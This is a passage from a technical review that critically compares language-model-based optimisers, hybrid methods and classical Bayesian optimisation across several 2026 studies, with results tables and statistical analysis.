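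| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Bayesian model's guesses were better training material than the correct answers, probably because the correct answers look partly random to a model that has only the history. Two users who made the same first choice may want different flights in the next round, but the Bayesian model's guess depends only on the evidence. In principle, enough correct answers would average out to the Bayesian model's probabilities, but 6,240 conversations were apparently too few.

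The skill partly transferred to tasks outside the training data. Bayesian training raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations, which have the same structure as the training task. It also raised accuracy from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products and long descriptions, though a model trained directly on shopping did better. With human users, the untrained models did well from the start because most people's preferences are predictable, such as wanting a cheaper flight, but they did not improve over the rounds. The Bayesian-trained models did improve, and they beat the untrained ones for at least some model families. They also beat the exact Bayesian program, probably because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences, which the program handled badly.

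Qiu, Sha and colleagues leave open whether the method works for continuous quantities, such as the error of a random forest, for larger models, or for models trained to reason, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on flights will tune hyperparameters better.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Bayesian-trained Gemma model picked the same flight as the exact Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the first four rounds, a test of coherence, made no significant difference to either model. When the Bayesian-trained model disagreed with the Bayesian, it gave the Bayesian's second choice an average probability of 52% and the Bayesian's last choice 17%.

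The model was still overconfident, putting more probability on its chosen flight than the Bayesian did. But its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the Bayesian's, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on correct answers. If a model is too confident overall but uncertain about the right candidates, a developer can correct it fairly easily by widening all its intervals by one factor estimated from past trials. This doesn't work if the model is confident about the wrong candidates.

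An alternative to training is to leave the probability calculations to ordinary software, as Domke (2025) does in *Large Language Bayes*. The language model turns an informal description of the problem into many formal statistical models, and standard inference software fits each one to the data and takes a weighted average of the results, so the language model contributes only prior knowledge. Similarly, in Qiu, Sha and colleagues' flight task, recommendations that code calculated from the model's stated beliefs were generally better than the model's own.

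### Overconfident branches in a decision tree

Zero-shot trees also depend on stated probabilities, and there are no labelled cases to correct them. In the step-by-step procedure of Carrasco and colleagues, a branch stops growing when the model gives one class a probability of 0.9 or more. During development, GPT-4o mini gave such high probabilities early on that the trees often had only one node.

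To prevent this, Carrasco and colleagues changed the prompt to warn the model that it may be overestimating, and to tell it not to give probabilities of 0.9 or more when there is little information, unless it is very sure. This keeps the trees growing, because a branch stops when the probability reaches 0.9. But a model can follow the instruction by writing 0.89 instead of 0.95, without estimating any more accurately how many patients in the branch are ill. They do not report whether the new probabilities matched the actual share of ill patients in the data.

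The same prompt also includes a reminder that splits usually make the groups purer, which could lead the model to raise the probability of illness in both branches, say from 55% to 85% and 70%. A program can detect that these estimates contradict each other by calculating each branch's share of the patients, since one share comes out negative.

Checking whether the probabilities are accurate takes only a few labelled cases. If a leaf has a stated probability of 0.9 and ten labelled patients reach it, about nine should belong to the predicted class. If the 0.9 were right, six or fewer would do so only about one time in eighty.

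## Comparing language models with standard optimisers at equal budgets

An optimiser with badly calibrated probabilities may still find good settings quickly. Researchers test whether a language model does by comparing it with GP search, TPE or random search on the same problem. Comparisons from 2026 had mixed results, partly because some gave the language model a head start unrelated to the model itself.

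### What an equal-budget comparison needs

Every method should search the same space, start from the same points, get the same number of evaluations and run enough times to show how much its result varies by chance. The starting point is easy to overlook. A developer usually gives a language model a sensible configuration to improve, while random search begins with a random draw. If the language model is ahead after one evaluation, its lead may come from the developer's configuration.

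A comparison of language-model methods also needs to use the same model and task description throughout. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) runs all the language-model methods it compares on Claude Opus 4.8, so that differences in results reflect the search strategy and not the model.

The scoring rule can change the result too. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each method five attempts to improve on a working baseline in each of 30 machine-learning projects with public code. A score of 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the project's reported result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305, while random search averaged −0.034 and TPE −0.113. But the score counts only the last of the five runs, which suits an agent that improves one configuration step by step. The last run of a random search is just another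 random draw, and a developer would keep the best of the five. Scoring the best run would probably help random search more than the agents, so the gap might then be smaller.

Most comparisons count evaluations or training time and leave out the time and money spent on running the language model. *Better Together, in the Right Order* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) reports both. A 20-evaluation search with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 158 seconds and used 26,000 tokens, which cost less than one cent. A simple classical learner took 0.04 seconds. If an evaluation takes one second, a developer could try about 160 more random configurations in the time gpt-oss-120b needs, so a comparison that counts only evaluations favours the language model.

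### A head start that came from the default

Rodrigues and colleagues, in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested whether the early lead comes from the language model or the starting configuration. On eight public tabular classification datasets, Claude Haiku could choose among logistic regression, random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines, and set their hyperparameters. The program always tried a fixed default first, a random forest with 100 trees and a maximum depth of 16. Haiku then received a description of the dataset, the best configuration so far and the history, and proposed one configuration at a time.

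Haiku's searches ran for 12 evaluations, including the default, while the standard optimisers ran for 40. The researchers repeated everything on five random splits of each dataset. The table gives the best cross-validation accuracy so far, in per cent. Cross-validation holds back each part of the training data in turn and scores the model on it.

| Evaluations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
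| Default configuration alone | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Haiku, starting from the default | 88.7 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.1 | not run on all tasks |
| Random search | 83.7 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| TPE | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| GP search | 86.3 | 88.0 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.9 |

Haiku's apparent five-point lead over random search after one evaluation came before it had proposed any configurations. Its proposals added 0.40 points by the twelfth evaluation. On the 30% of each dataset that no method used for tuning, the configurations it chose scored 0.01 points lower than the default (interval −0.22 to 0.19).

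When random search also started from the default, Haiku led by 0.20 points after two evaluations. The lead was gone after five, and random search was ahead by 0.37 points after 12.

The early columns are also a weak test of TPE and the GP, because both came from Optuna, a software library whose versions draw their first ten configurations at random by default. With this setting, a language model that beats TPE within ten evaluations has only beaten random sampling. If Chan and Mora Jimenez kept that default, half of TPE's 20 trials were random in the test where DeepSeek won 35 of 36 runs.

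On seven of the eight tables, nearly every method ended within about a point of the default, so those tables provide little evidence about which optimiser is better. On the eighth, a four-class dataset called vehicle, the default scored 73.5% and Haiku 73.3%, while random search reached 82.4%, TPE 81.4% and the GP 79.8%. Haiku kept proposing reasonable configurations near the default, and giving it 40 evaluations instead of 12 did not improve its best score. Random search does not favour reasonable configurations, so it also tried parts of the space that Haiku never visited.

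Rodrigues and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven models, and some newer ones did not get stuck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both reached 82.0% on the vehicle dataset within 12 proposals, while the other five, including GPT-5-chat, stayed between 73% and 75%. The two strongest models beat the default by about one point on average over the eight tables, so the conclusion that the model adds nothing on held-out data applies to Haiku but not to them. Almost all of that gain came from vehicle, and without it all seven models tied. One dataset is weak evidence both that Haiku fails to explore and that the stronger models can.

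### Fourteen settings and three seeds

Small tables leave little room for one optimiser to outperform another. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, chose a harder problem, training a language model with about 50 million weights. They started from autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits a training script. They extracted 14 settings from the script, including the number of layers, the batch size and four learning rates.

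Each trial trained the small model for five minutes, and each method had 24 hours of training time per random seed, with three seeds. The score is the number of bits the trained model uses to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. All methods started from Karpathy's default, which scores about 0.991. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over the three seeds, of each method's best score.

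| Method | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B proposing settings directly | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |

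The two methods in which Qwen chose values for the 14 settings failed in opposite ways. Direct proposal hardly moved from the default. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its consecutive trials were 0.06 apart on average, compared with 0.41 for TPE. LLAMBO's consecutive trials were 1.22 apart, close to the 1.38 of random search, and its score was also close to that of random search.

LLAMBO received the full history of crashes and still ran out of memory in almost half its trials. Ferreira and colleagues see this as a sign that small and mid-sized models lose track of past failures, and conclude that avoiding crashes matters more than searching widely. But LLAMBO's weakness was the quality of its proposals. A crash takes less than 30 seconds and a successful trial takes five minutes, so LLAMBO still completed about 258 successful trials, against about 282 for TPE and 250 for random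 search.

The program may have added to the problem by recording every crash as a score of 100, which it does to make standard optimisers avoid that region. LLAMBO's sampler sets its target from the best and worst scores so far. If the penalty enters that formula, a best score of 0.98 and the usual α of −0.1 give a target of 0.98 + 0.1 × 99.02, or about 10.9. The prompt would then contain a target score worse than having no language model would give, since an uncompressed byte takes only eight bits.

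Three seeds are enough to separate the top and bottom of the table. TPE beat random search by 0.0105, more than six times the standard error of the difference. Its lead over LLAMBO is 3.6 standard errors, so it is probably real too. But LLAMBO's lead over random search is less than half a standard error, and the order of TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES could easily change with other seeds. CMA-ES ranged from 0.9741 in its best run to 0.9829 in its worst.

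Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 falls short of TPE when it edits the code. The gap is 0.0002, a tenth of a standard error, so this experiment can't distinguish the two. If the standard deviation is 0.002, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.002 requires about 16 seeds per method. Few researchers can do that many runs when each needs 24 hours of training.

The choice of models also limits the result. The methods that relied only on a language model to choose the 14 settings used Qwen models of up to 27 billion weights, with reasoning mode switched off. The stronger models either edited code or worked inside Centaur, a hybrid of a language model and CMA-ES. The experiment therefore does not show how well Opus 4.6 would choose the 14 settings on its own.

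### Greedy search on problems without names

Redko and colleagues removed almost all information about each problem from the prompt, leaving only the allowed ranges and the history of points and losses. Three open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and CMA-ES each had 50 trials per problem. Some problems were invented formulas with two inputs. Others involved finding two hidden parameters of a physical system, such as a pendulum or an electrical circuit. The rest came from BBOB, a standard collection of test functions for optimisers.

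The table gives wins against CMA-ES, averaged over the three models. The last two columns show how widely each method searched. They give the area of the smallest circle (or, with five inputs, the volume of the smallest ball) that is centred on the trials and contains them all, as a share of the search space.

| Problems | Language model wins | CMA-ES wins | Coverage, language model | Coverage, CMA-ES |
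|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions, two inputs | 82 | 18 | 35% | 45% |
| 100 physical systems, two inputs | 40 | 60 | 22% | 71% |
| 48 BBOB functions, two inputs | 26 | 22 | 26% | 37% |
| 48 BBOB functions, five inputs | 13 | 35 | 20% | 41% |

The language models won 82 to 18 in the first row. Redko and colleagues write in their abstract that language models underperform classic methods in function optimisation, but this holds only for the physical systems and the five-input functions. The evidence on the physical systems is modest, because two equally good methods would still produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 60 about one time in eighteen. The five-input result is much less likely to be due to chance.

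Redko and colleagues attribute the 82 wins to the many local minima of the invented functions, where moving downhill from almost anywhere leads to a good value. The way they built the functions strengthens this effect, because the loss is the absolute value of a formula F and is therefore exactly zero along a whole curve wherever F changes sign. A search that only moves downhill is likely to meet such a curve. By contrast, a physical system has one correct pair of parameters, and a search that starts in the wrong part of the space has to leave that part to find them. Win counts also ignore margins, so a loss of 0.0001 counts as a win over 0.0002 just as it does over 1.

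The language models' paths were close to straight lines. The distance between the first and last trial, divided by the path's total length, is 1 for a straight path and about 0.14 for a random walk of 50 steps. On the physical systems, the language models averaged 0.68 and CMA-ES averaged 0.17.

To test directly whether the models search greedily, always continuing from the best point so far, the researchers scored ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function and had each model propose five more. Every proposal was closest to the best point, not to the most recent one. Adding the instruction "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!" to the prompt made no difference. The models' written reasoning described small steps that imitate following a gradient. A method that uses expected improvement would sometimes have tried a distant, uncertain point instead.

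More trials did not help the models catch up. On the five-input functions, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost to CMA-ES by 12 to 36 after 50 trials and by 5 to 43 after 100.

### When greedy search is good enough

Greedy search works well if it starts in the right region, and on familiar problems a language model often starts there. Yitao Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, used a Claude Opus 4.6 agent on three tuning tasks. In each round the agent studied the training logs and proposed a change, and the program kept it only if the validation score improved. The table compares the average of three agent runs with the standard optimiser that scored highest on test data.

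| Task | Agent | Evaluations | Best standard optimiser | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 16 settings (accuracy) | 0.852 | about 8 | 0.855 (random search) | 30 |
| Fine-tuning a small language model, 8 settings (accuracy) | 0.924 | about 9 | 0.922 (TPE) | 20 |
| XGBoost on the Adult census table, 12 settings (ROC-AUC) | 0.9314 | about 13 | 0.9317 (CMA-ES) | 50 |

Li estimates that three runs cannot distinguish differences below about 0.005, and every difference in the table is smaller than that. The agent's advantage is that it needed fewer evaluations. However, the gap may be smaller than it looks, because 20, 30 and 50 are the standard optimisers' full budgets, and they may have reached their scores earlier. The agent also started from a working default. SMAC very probably did not, since it ended the image task at 0.840, below the default's 0.845.

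The difference in failed trials is stronger evidence of an advantage for the agent. On the image task, 60% of random search's trials and 33% of SMAC's gave an accuracy below 0.15, close to the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten classes. None of the agent's roughly 25 trials scored that low. Language models can choose learning rates that suit the training algorithm, which matters when every failed trial costs money or material.

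Li also tried simulated annealing, a classical remedy for greedy search that sometimes accepts a worse configuration so that the search can escape a local optimum. The probability of accepting is exp(−d / T), where d is the loss in score and T is a number that shrinks as the search goes on. On the Adult table, annealing used about 28 evaluations instead of 13 and scored the same. Running three agents in parallel, with instructions to look in different regions, did not help either. Li's explanation is that the model's proposals all fall in one narrow region with a single best point, so there is no worse local optimum to escape.

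That region does not always contain the best configuration. On the Adult table, every version of the agent ended with trees of depth five to seven. CMA-ES found its optimum at depth eight, with one very strong penalty and another almost absent, a combination that no agent run reached. The gap was only 0.0003 on Adult, but it was nine points on the vehicle table, where Haiku also stayed in its usual region. Adult is also among the public tables that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had partly memorised, and Li could not tell whether Opus 4.6 reasoned its way to good settings or remembered them.

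### Twenty evaluations on 105 software tasks

Results from a dozen tasks or fewer depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Srinivasan and Menzies used 105 datasets from software engineering. Each dataset is a table of configurations with known results, such as database settings and the speed each one gives. A method may look up the results of 20 rows and then returns the best one. The researchers ran every method 20 times per dataset and counted a method as "top tier" if its results were statistically indistinguishable from the best method's.

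Srinivasan and Menzies wrote SNAP, a language-model optimiser in the style of OPRO, and ran it on gpt-oss-120b. They compared it mainly with EZR, a simple classical learner. EZR looks up a few random rows and divides them into a small best group and the rest. It then repeatedly looks up the row closest to the centre of the best group and furthest from the centre of the rest.

| Method | Datasets on which it was top tier |
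|---|---|
| SNAP (language model alone) | 79 (75%) |
| EZR (no language model) | 75 (71%) |
| Random selection of 20 rows | 51 (49%) |

The language model was ahead on four datasets out of 105, which Srinivasan and Menzies do not count as a real difference. When EZR looked up the first ten rows and SNAP looked up the rest, the combination reached 85%. Random selection did as well as any other method on almost half of the datasets, so those datasets cannot distinguish a good method from random selection.

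The researchers kept only datasets on which every method completed all its runs, which removed 22 of the original 127. This could favour either side, because the results would leave out the failures of any method that often timed out. EZR was the only standard optimiser tested, because it had beaten SMAC and TPE on the same collection in earlier work.

The number of settings also seems to matter. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, another 2026 study, by Srinivasan and Menzies, found language models competitive only below about a dozen features, with Bayesian search ahead beyond that. This roughly agrees with the results on Ferreira's 14 settings, but the limit is not fixed at a dozen. Redko's models, working without names, were already losing at five inputs, while Li's agent, which had names and training logs, remained competitive at 16.

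### Agents that can run code

*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) is the most recent comparison and the most favourable to language models. It covered five kinds of problem and gave every method the same initial results and the same number of evaluations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was tested in two versions. The direct version read the description and the history and named the next candidate. The agent version could also write and run programs before each choice, for instance to fit its own model to the results.

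The agent scored higher than the best standard optimiser on four of the five problems, including molecular design. On that problem it scored 0.840, while the direct version scored 0.565. The table gives results for the other four problems. TuRBO is a GP method that searches inside a small region and moves or resizes it as results come in.

| Problem | Direct | Agent | GP search | TuRBO | CMA-ES |
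|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions (BBOB) | 0.460 | 0.661 | 0.497 | 0.592 | 0.484 |
| Hyperparameters (Bayesmark) | 0.519 | 0.554 | 0.432 | 0.387 | 0.361 |
| Database settings | 0.388 | 0.525 | 0.531 | 0.660 | 0.499 |
| Chip layout | 0.465 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.438 | 0.311 |

The agent did best on functions without meaningful names, where Redko's models had struggled. This is probably because it could run code. It could fit a curve to the results instead of guessing the next point from a list of numbers, and it may have won partly by programming a standard optimiser.

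The score rewards early progress because it adds 70% of the best result so far, averaged over the whole search, to 30% of the final one. Suppose one method reaches a quality of 0.8 on its first trial and never improves, while another climbs steadily from 0 to 1. The first scores 0.8 and the second about 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, although the second ends with the better configuration. This ranking suits a developer who may have to stop the search at an unpredictable moment, but not one who only needs the final configuration.

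Chen and colleagues count only evaluations towards the budget, so the agent's thinking and computing don't use any of it. When they compared seven models as the agent, they also recorded token costs, which differed widely between models with similar scores. For every model except GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another model was both better and cheaper.

### Agents that change the design

Some problems have no fixed list of settings. Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Over 27 days, the agents chose the pretrained network that processes the frames, the network that combines frames over time, the loss function and the training settings. There were 108,000 possible combinations, not counting continuous values.

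The choice of networks explained 94% of the variation in results, or 50% when Li gave every combination of networks equal weight. Even the lower share is large, which favours a method that can use prior knowledge about the networks. The agents settled on V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, which suits the task better than networks trained on single images. They also proposed joining the outputs of three pretrained networks, which the original search space did not include. The best version of this design ranked tenth.

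After 50 experiments the agents' best average precision (a measure of how well the system ranks collisions above other clips) was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. The comparison was not equal, because Li started counting after the last of four software bugs was fixed. By then the agents had the results of about 7,500 earlier experiments and had discovered V-JEPA 2 ten days before, while random search started with nothing. Both figures are also higher than 0.9245, which Li gives as the best validation result of the whole campaign, so they must come from some other measurement.

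A later standard optimiser could search the same 108,000 combinations, but only the agents could add the joined networks. A person had to find the bugs. One bug caused the agents' choice of loss function to be ignored without any warning, so they kept proposing values for it.

### Where a language model comes out ahead

Language models do best against standard optimisers when the evaluation budget is small. How long their early lead lasts depends on what the standard optimiser starts with. Haiku led random search for fewer than five evaluations when the search began with a good default. On the 105 software tasks, EZR had nearly caught up after 20 evaluations. In Ferreira's experiment, with around 300 trials, TPE was far ahead of the language models that chose settings.

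Descriptive parameter names help, but the model also has to be familiar with the subject. In Chen's experiments, describing the task to the agent generally helped, while more specific advice helped less reliably. The direct version beat the GP, TuRBO and CMA-ES on hyperparameters, which many tutorials cover. It lost to all three on database settings, which also have descriptive names but whose best values depend on the particular machine and workload.

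Redko and colleagues found the same limit when language models wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. At the benchmark's usual input sizes, a language model in a feedback loop did about as well as MetaSchedule, a standard search tool. At unusually small sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases. MetaSchedule ran with its default settings and may have had more evaluations than the language model. But in a separate test the models reused the same few internal parameter values whatever the input size, which made kernels up to 1.76 times slower than the best ones.

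Open-ended problems suit language models because a standard optimiser cannot start until someone has listed the settings and their ranges. When Ferreira and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B edit the training script instead of choosing 14 numbers, its best score improved from 0.9904 to 0.9814. The 0.8-billion-weight version did no better editing the script than choosing the numbers. But once the researchers had extracted the 14 settings, the standard optimisers matched Qwen's edited code in about a quarter of the training time.

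## Combining a language model with a standard optimiser

A language model starts a search with knowledge from text, while a standard optimiser usually makes better use of a long list of results. Hybrid methods try to combine these advantages. Depending on the method, the model may propose some of the points, name regions to search, predict results, pick the acquisition rule, or run the whole search after training on thousands of earlier searches.

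### Proposing some of the points

Centaur, which Ferreira and colleagues built for their problem with 14 settings, runs CMA-ES and gives a language model some of the trials.

1. CMA-ES draws a configuration from its current Gaussian distribution.
2. On about 70% of trials, the program runs that configuration.
3. On the other 30%, the model receives the configuration along with the distribution's mean (its centre), step size (its overall width) and covariance matrix (which settings vary together). The prompt also lists the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The model outputs a configuration of its own.
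4. CMA-ES updates its distribution on every result, including results from the model's configurations.

The researchers chose CMA-ES because its state is easy to write as text. The mean is itself a configuration and the step size is a single number, whereas TPE's densities or a GP's posterior would be hard to summarise in a prompt.

The 27-billion-weight Qwen model changed every CMA-ES proposal, and the 0.8-billion-weight version changed 95% of them. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits graphics processors, and the attention to short-range, which needs less memory. The trial gave the best result so far in that run.

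| Method | Best score, mean and standard deviation over three seeds (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 |
| Centaur with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 ± 0.0013 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |

Ferreira and colleagues write that even the 0.8-billion-weight model outperforms every standard method, but its lead of 0.0002 over TPE is too small to support that claim. The 27-billion-weight version's lead of 0.0005 is also well within the spread between seeds. Only the Opus version beats TPE by more than either method's standard deviation. Its lead of 0.0029 is about 2.2 standard errors, but with three seeds a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

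There is better evidence that Centaur is more consistent than CMA-ES, because the results of all four versions varied much less between seeds than those of CMA-ES alone. It is less clear how the model helps. In the one run that the researchers analysed in detail, the model chose 32% of the trials, and these produced 25% of the records, so they were no more likely to set a record than the trials CMA-ES chose. The model may have helped mainly by giving CMA-ES useful results to learn from.

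Ferreira and colleagues also varied the model's share of the trials, with two seeds per share and three for the usual 30%.

| Share of trials given to the model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9744 | 0.9748 | 0.9766 | 0.9768 | 0.9849 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9758 | 0.9748 | 0.9763 | 0.9746 | 0.9902 |

When the language model chose up to 50% of the trials, the differences were too small to mean much with so few seeds. At 80%, both versions did worse than CMA-ES alone. The larger model ended at 0.9902, close to the 0.9904 it reached when it chose all the settings itself. CMA-ES still chose a fifth of the trials, but it also learned from the model's trials. If most of those were close to the default configuration, its search distribution probably shrank towards the default too.

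### Naming the regions to search

A language model may be able to name a promising example without being good at filling a whole batch. LLMNN (LLM-guided nearest neighbour) therefore has the model name only five genes in each round. A program then fills the batch of 128 with the untested genes closest to those five, using embeddings built from data on which genes cancer cells depend on. The results go into the next prompt. Gupta and colleagues tested LLMNN on the same five gene screens they had used for shuffled feedback.

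The table gives the number of hits with Claude 4 Sonnet in the version where the model outputs only gene names. In the control runs, the program picked the central genes at random.

| Method | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMNN | 179.4 | 95.2 | 68.2 | 63.6 | 47.2 |
| LLMNN with random central genes | 76 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 36.8 | 29.4 |
| Agent that picks the whole batch, with a gene-search tool | 65.2 | 83.6 | 38.6 | 45.8 | 60 |
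| Linear UCB | 110 | 98 | 51 | 75 | 87 |

LLMNN found 35% to 58% fewer hits when its central genes were chosen at random, so the model's choices matter. LLMNN also beat the agent on four of the five screens. But linear UCB beat LLMNN on both Sanchez screens, whichever of five language models LLMNN used. Linear UCB also found more of the best molecules than LLMNN with Claude 4 Sonnet on two of three chemical datasets. Gupta and colleagues suggest that assuming similar candidates behave similarly works poorly for molecules.

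LLMNN did much worse in a later test. Compared with random selection on the 20 newer screens that Edwards and colleagues used, LLMNN found 2.39 times as many hits, while Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own found 4.71 times as many. A strong 2026 model can list genes related to a promising one itself, so a fixed measure of similarity may add little.

### Acting as a cheap measurement

A language model can predict the result of an experiment for a tiny fraction of what the experiment costs. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, treat these predictions as a second, less reliable instrument. Engineers have long combined a rough simulator with a few real tests in this way. The surrogate for the real result at setting x is

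f_R(x) = ρ × f_L(x) + δ(x).

Here f_L is a GP fitted to the model's predictions, ρ is a scaling factor and δ is a GP fitted to the remaining error. The search then works as follows.

1. The model proposes three starting points for real experiments. It also predicts the results at about 50 other points spread evenly over the search space.
2. The program estimates ρ from the points that have both a prediction and a real result, then fits δ to the differences.
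3. An acquisition function picks two candidates, and the model predicts the result of each.
4. For each candidate, the program calculates how much of the surrogate's uncertainty comes from δ:

p = σ_δ² / (ρ²σ_L² + σ_δ²).

If p is above a threshold of 0.75, the laboratory runs the experiment. Otherwise the program adds only the prediction to the data.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and σ_L is 0.4, so the model's part of the variance is 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.04. If σ_δ is 0.3, then p = 0.09 / 0.13 = 0.69 and the prediction is enough. If σ_δ is 0.4, then p = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80 and the laboratory runs the experiment. A new prediction reduces σ_L nearby but leaves σ_δ unchanged, which raises p, so a program that keeps collecting predictions in one place will normally end up testing there. If the predictions have no relation to the results, ρ should fall towards zero, which raises p towards 1 and turns the method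 into ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

LABO had the best average result on six tasks from chemistry, materials science, energy and nutrition, with five runs of each method per task. To check whether the predictions mattered, the researchers replaced them with random values from the same range on one task, designing a porous material that separates xenon from krypton. The search became slower and ended with a worse material. LABO also beat an ordinary GP search that started from the same three points, so its advantage did not come only from the starting points.

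Raising the threshold makes the search rely more on predictions. The table gives the final result on two tasks (higher is better) and the number of predictions per real experiment.

| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porous material, final result | 10.78 ± 0.28 | 11.23 ± 0.16 | 11.17 ± 0.12 |
| Porous material, predictions per experiment | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Fullerene reaction, final result | 0.9490 ± 0.0019 | 0.9512 ± 0.0012 | 0.9499 ± 0.0010 |
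| Fullerene reaction, predictions per experiment | 1.5 | 3.9 | 14.6 |

Chen, Yuan and colleagues write that high thresholds place too much trust in the model and can mislead the search. But the losses at 0.85 are small, within the spread between runs on the porous material and about one standard deviation on the fullerene reaction. Using too few predictions hurt results more clearly on the porous material. The researchers also used 0.75, the value that did best here, in their main comparison, which includes both tasks, so that comparison may slightly overstate LABO's performance.

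Random values are a fairly easy test because they don't favour any region. A model that is confidently wrong about where the best settings lie could do more harm.

### Choosing the acquisition rule

No single acquisition function is best on every problem or at every stage of a search. Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, let a language model choose one at each step. Their system, LMABO, fits an ordinary GP and writes a short summary of the search, which gives the trials used and remaining, the best value so far, the distance from the last trial to its nearest neighbour, and the GP's length scales. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picks one of twelve acquisition functions and gives a reason. Ordinary code finds the point where that function is highest.

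The researchers tested LMABO on 50 problems, 20 of them hyperparameter tuning tasks from Bayesmark. They measured the area under each method's regret curve and divided it by the smallest area any method achieved on that problem, so 1 is the best possible score. LMABO averaged 1.21, compared with 1.34 for always using expected improvement, 1.43 for choosing randomly among the twelve rules, and 2.67 for LLAMBO. LMABO mostly picked expected improvement, a numerically more stable version of it, or Thompson sampling, which draws one random function from the surrogate and tests its best point. Choosing randomly among these three scored 1.42, so when LMABO uses each rule seems to matter.

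The gain depends heavily on the prompt. LMABO scored 1.40 when the prompt left out the number of remaining trials and 1.50 when it left out the GP's length scales and output scale. Without the instruction to avoid rules that had just failed to improve the result, it scored 1.92, because the model kept choosing those rules. All three versions did worse than expected improvement alone. With the small model Qwen3-8B, LMABO scored 1.48.

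### Training a model on past searches

Another approach trains the language model to imitate an optimiser. *SemanticOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen 3.5 27B on more than 100,000 searches by HEBO, a strong Bayesian optimiser. HEBO ran on artificial functions and on problems that another language model had invented and described in words. For each function, the researchers ran HEBO with three surrogates and kept the best run. The model learned to output the next configuration with a predicted mean and standard deviation.

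In use, the model receives a description of the problem and proposes five starting points. At each later step it proposes two points, and code picks the one with the higher expected improvement by the model's own predictions. The table gives scores after 25 evaluations, averaged over nine benchmarks and for three of them individually. A score of 1 means the search found the best value, and 0 means it did no better than the typical random configuration.

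| Benchmark | SemanticOpt | GPT-5.4 | HEBO with a GP | Qwen without the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 0.904 | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.822 |
| Aircraft wing sections | 0.797 | 0.581 | 0.738 | 0.462 |
| Neural network designs | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.956 |
| Chemical process simulation | 0.866 | 0.922 | 0.934 | 0.665 |

SemanticOpt scored best on three of the nine benchmarks, and Meindl and colleagues had created all three themselves. GPT-5.4 scored best on three benchmarks built from published data, and they suspect that it had memorised some of the answers. Its score of 0.999 on the neural network design benchmark, which uses a public table of results, fits that explanation.

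On a set of neural network tuning tasks, SemanticOpt and HEBO started from the same five points, chosen by GPT-5.4. SemanticOpt then did about as well as HEBO with a GP, so on these tasks the training only brought the model up to the level of the standard method. The training also made the smaller 9-billion-weight model much worse at choosing starting points. Developers who use such a model should check that it has kept its knowledge of the subject.

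### Whether the model should go first or last

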